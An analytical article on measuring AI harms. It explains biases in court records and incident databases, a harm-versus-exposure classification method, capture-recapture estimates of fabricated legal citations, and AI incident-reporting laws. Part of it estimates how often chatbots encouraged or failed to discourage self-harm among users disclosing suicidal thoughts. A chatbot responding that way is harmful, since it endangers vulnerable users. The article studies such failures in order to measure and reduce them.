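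An agency's budget can make its number of cases almost meaningless as a measure of how often companies break the law. An agency with enough staff for ten AI cases a year will bring roughly ten, whether companies broke the law 50 times or 5,000 times. It will also tend to choose cases it can win with little work. For the FTC, that favours cases about unsupported advertising claims over cases about injuries, where it would have to show that a product caused the harm.

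Some reports reach a regulator but never become public. The EU's AI Act requires certain companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities have no duty to publish the reports. California's law on advanced AI developers covers only a few companies and the most serious incidents, and it does not require publication either. Such mandatory reporting may inform officials without adding to the public record.

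### News, language and the incident databases

Researchers often compare legal records with incident databases, which depend on journalists rather than on anyone having a legal claim. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and concluded that it is not representative of the types or frequency of AI harms. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, volunteers submit only a small fraction of what journalists publish, and nearly all the articles are in English.

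A few volunteers can shape the whole collection. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of its 657 incidents by May 2024. Richards and colleagues suspected that seven incidents about ShotSpotter, a system police use to locate gunfire by sound, reflected the interests of a small group of editors. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of its importance. One frequent contributor told Richards and colleagues that the search for more articles sometimes ended because time ran out.

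Where a failure happens also has a large effect on whether it is recorded. In another database, AIAAIC, Agarwal and Nene attributed 424 of 905 incidents (47%) to the United States, 59 to Britain and 21 to India, although India has about 20 times as many people as Britain. Americans may well use more AI, but British newspapers and English-speaking volunteers probably explain much of the difference between Britain and India. Lists of court decisions, including Charlotin's, are similarly skewed, partly because courts in some other countries, such as Germany, publish only a small share of their judgments.

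The way a database groups articles also affects its totals. In 2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while a monitor run by the OECD had 9,218. Human editors decide what counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor uses software that groups news articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later can be counted as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

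Many of those 77 entries were about lawsuits. Reporters write about suits when they are filed, and their articles then enter the databases, so a single complaint can put a failure in both a court file and an incident database.

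## What can be inferred from a biased record

Some failures are far more likely than others to reach the record, but a single well-documented case still proves that a failure can happen. *Farris*, for example, shows that a legal AI tool can produce false quotations, regardless of how many other lawyers had the same problem or how the case came to light.

A detailed case can also show how a failure happened. Cruise's engineers, for example, could correct the robotaxi's misreading of the collision without knowing how often such errors occur.

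Each case also adds to a lower bound on the true total. If the entries in Damien Charlotin's list are correct and distinct, courts had issued at least 2,334 decisions involving hallucinated material by late November 2026, and any decisions he missed would make the total larger. Because of duplicates, the 77 entries about chatbots and self-harm in the OECD's monitor support a lower bound of only three cases.

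Rates, trends and rankings need correction. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count mixes how often a system causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm.

The share of harms that is recorded does not affect a trend if it stays the same. A database that records one harm in 1,000 every year gives a total that is far too low but the correct growth rate. Ranking companies or tools requires the recorded share to be the same for each, which is unlikely.

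Abraham and colleagues tested the limits of news-based data by comparing 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires. The database had no such incidents in 57% of the months from July 2014 to February 2025, and reports appeared an average of 170 days after the events. They concluded that statistical models fitted to such data cannot determine risk on their own.

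### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for judging trends from public data. The analyst starts with a precise question that includes a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a period. "Are chatbots getting more dangerous?" doesn't define any of these clearly, so two analysts could count different things and both answer it correctly.

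The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

- Tier 1: a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
- Tier 2: an estimate that combines several partial sources.
- Tier 3: a range from experts.
- Tier 4: no estimate. The analyst abstains if the experts cannot agree, or if their range spans more than a factor of 100.

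Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per exposure. The two trends together determine the category:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the question is unclassifiable.

Their main case study is about conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It asks in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. Nobody had published a direct count, so the team built a Tier 2 estimate in three steps:

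1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them American. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI platforms gives 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every chatbot gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
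3. OpenAI also published test results for its models' replies to such users. From these the team estimated that ChatGPT mishandled about 60% of the conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Mishandled conversations (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
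| Share mishandled (harm per exposure) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the category is "mitigating", even though the number of mishandled conversations grew by 1.6 million. The team assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A simulation using these margins gave a 59% weight to mitigating, 32% to unclassifiable and 10% to escalating. The assumed error margins are rough judgements, so the weights are less precise than they look.

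The database entries grew twice as fast as exposure, so using them to measure harm would have led to the opposite conclusion. But six of the 12 entries for 2025 are safety tests or general reports. Entries about individual people rose from two in 2024 to six in 2025, exactly matching the growth in exposure. These entries mostly concern people who came to harm, which is much rarer than a bad reply, and the lawsuits of 2025 probably made reporters more likely to cover such cases.

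The case study does not independently confirm that chatbots became safer. The team used the same 0.15% for both years, so the exposure trend reflects only the growth in users. The fall in harm per exposure comes entirely from OpenAI's grading of its own models, which the team extended to competitors. OpenAI tested on difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, though an error of the same proportion in both years would not affect the trend.

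Annual totals also do not show the decline within 2025. On the same assumptions, mishandled conversations fell from roughly 650,000 in July to about 130,000 in December. By this estimate, harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024 but was well below its 2024 level by the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such reversals within a period.

The method was also applied to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, but it could classify neither, because attackers do not report what they attempt and failed attacks often leave no trace.

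### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture–recapture, also works for lists of court decisions. Suppose one compiler has found n₁ decisions, another has found n₂, and m decisions are on both lists. If the second compiler searched independently, the second list should contain the same fraction of the first list's decisions as of all N decisions. So m/n₁ = n₂/N, which gives

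N ≈ n₁n₂/m

If one list has 1,200 decisions, another has 900, and 720 appear on both, the estimated total is 1,500 (1,200 × 900 ÷ 720). The two lists together contain 1,380 different decisions, so about 120 are missing from both.

Copying makes the estimate too low because it increases the overlap. Suppose the second compiler had taken 360 of the 720 shared decisions from the first list. The compiler's own searches would then have found only 540 decisions, of which 360 were on the first list. The estimate from independent searches is 1,200 × 540/360 = 1,800, so copying would have lowered the estimate by 300. Lists of citation cases have this problem. Liu and colleagues, for instance, merged Charlotin's data into their own list, so the overlap between the two cannot be used to estimate how many cases both have missed.

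Even if neither compiler copies the other, the estimate can be too low because some decisions are easier to find than others. If each compiler finds 90% of 1,000 conspicuous decisions and 10% of 1,000 obscure ones, each list will have 1,000 decisions, with about 820 in common, and the formula will give about 1,220 instead of 2,000. Incident databases probably have both problems, since Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor share many news sources.

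A better candidate for a second list of court decisions is the data behind Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), which reported a sevenfold increase in such cases in 2025. If Bloomberg Law compiled its data independently of Charlotin's, comparing the two could show roughly how many decisions are missing from both. The comparison could not show how many fake citations courts have missed, because both lists include only cases that a court wrote about.

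### Checking a random sample of filings

To count the fake citations that courts missed, researchers would have to check filings that nobody had complained about. If they picked 1,000 briefs at random and found fake citations in ten of them, they could estimate the rate at 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

*The New Pro Se* (2026) examines 12,451 federal complaints by self-represented litigants, a sample that is not limited to people whom a court had caught misusing AI. It flags some of the 5,167 complaints from after ChatGPT's release as AI-written. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the flagged ones had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the others. Among those on standard forms, the flagged ones had a lower median, 4.44 compared with 5.79. These figures do not show how many of the citations are false.

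Automated checkers would make a large audit affordable, but their false alarms could dominate the result. If a share p of citations is false, and the checker flags a share s of the false ones and a share f of the genuine ones, then

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

In Liu and colleagues' test, Claude Code found 63% of the errors, and about three-quarters of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in their material were false, far more than in ordinary briefs. These results imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 6% of the genuine citations. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 citations, 100 of them false. At the same rates, Claude Code would catch 63 of the false ones and flag about 600 genuine ones. If every flag were counted as a false citation, the measured rate would be nearly 7% instead of 1%.

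Solving the equation for p corrects for this, but only if f is known very accurately. An auditor who believed f was 5% instead of 6% would estimate from the same flags that 2.7% of the citations were false. It is safer to have a person look up every flagged citation. The auditor would then have 63 confirmed fakes, and dividing by 0.63 to allow for those the checker missed would give the correct total of 100.

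An automated audit of citations can be badly wrong. In January 2026, the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of research on language models led nowhere. A reader's question prompted İlter to check again, using the surveys' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

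The original software often joined a reference's identifier to the text that followed it, then reported the source as invented when the lookup failed. None of the 939 references it flagged turned out to be fabricated. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications. İlter's revised method therefore records "not found" and "not checked" as separate results. No second person independently checked the new verdicts, but even if all four unresolved references were fabricated, the fabrication rate would be under 0.2%.

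Eleven of the 13 fabrications were in two papers. If fake citations in court are similarly concentrated in a few briefs, an audit of 1,000 citations from 20 briefs would be much weaker evidence about briefs in general than an audit of 1,000 citations from 500 briefs.

False alarms can also create a false trend. Liu and colleagues note that free databases are more likely to lack the obscure cases that newer models cite. An audit that relied on those databases could therefore flag more real cases as fake each year, even if the true rate of fake citations stayed the same.

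Princeton CITP suggests that courts explore automated screening of documents at or before filing. A court that screened every filing and recorded the total would know both the number of fake citations and the number of filings. But people who know that a court will check their citations are likely to be more careful, so the results would not describe courts without screening.

### What AI companies have to report

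Outside court filings, researchers usually cannot collect a random sample, because companies hold the logs. A legal duty to report incidents could provide some of the missing data, but as of May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues knew of very few laws that impose such a duty specifically for AI.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Businesses that only use such a model do not have this duty.

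The Act also requires reports to national authorities about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the bodies writing the technical standards missed two deadlines in 2025. The amendment that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first of the rules would have applied.

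There will probably be few reports about high-risk systems before those dates. The delay therefore affects failures that courts rarely see, such as unfair scores. Even afterwards, a company can report only what it notices.

The public may learn little from the reports. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires national authorities to maintain confidentiality, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one is required to combine the reports that different authorities receive. Even annual totals by type of failure would help researchers, and authorities could publish them without naming companies.

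California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Its reporting rules apply to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Individual reports are confidential, but from 2027 the state's emergency services office must produce an annual summary with anonymised totals. A similar New York law will apply from 2027. A chatbot that invents a court case for a lawyer would normally fall outside all of these laws.

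*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, recommends compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. The database could collect near misses that no law covers, but researchers could not use it to calculate incident rates, because they would not know what share of incidents people had reported.

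Insurers could supply some of the missing exposure data, since they know how many policies they have sold as well as how many claims they have paid. For now, general policies cover most AI risk without mentioning it, so insurers cannot easily separate the AI claims from the rest. Trout and colleagues also warn that AI agents are changing too fast for past losses to be a reliable guide. An incident rate from official reports has the same problem, because the reports may describe models that companies have already replaced.

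Even complete incident reports would not be enough to calculate an incident rate. A chatbot developer would also have to disclose how much people use its product, as Waymo does with its mileage.

### Acting before the data are good

Insisting on representative data can delay action on failures that are already proved. Abraham and colleagues write that governance decisions "cannot wait for perfect data" and point out that governments had to act on incomplete case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic.

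This argument is strongest when a lower bound is enough to justify the cost. Suppose a court system could screen filings for $1 million a year and prevent half of all fake citations, each of which wastes $3,000 of other people's time. If judges already know of 1,000 fakes a year, screening would save at least $1.5 million a year. Finding more fakes would strengthen the case. Similarly, Michigan's unemployment agency did not need an exact error rate before it stopped using MiDAS to accuse people of fraud without review.

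The argument is much weaker when an agency has to choose between problems. If it always acts on the failures with the most evidence, it will neglect those that leave little, such as wrong benefit scores.

Abraham and colleagues propose having experts judge which of six phases a type of harm has reached, from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. This is quicker than waiting for a reliable rate, but people may mistake the judgements for measurements. They cite a blog post from the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a headline in *The Guardian* said a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

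Acting early can also make later measurement harder. A court that introduces screening without first checking a random sample of old filings will have no baseline for judging whether screening reduced the number of fake citations.
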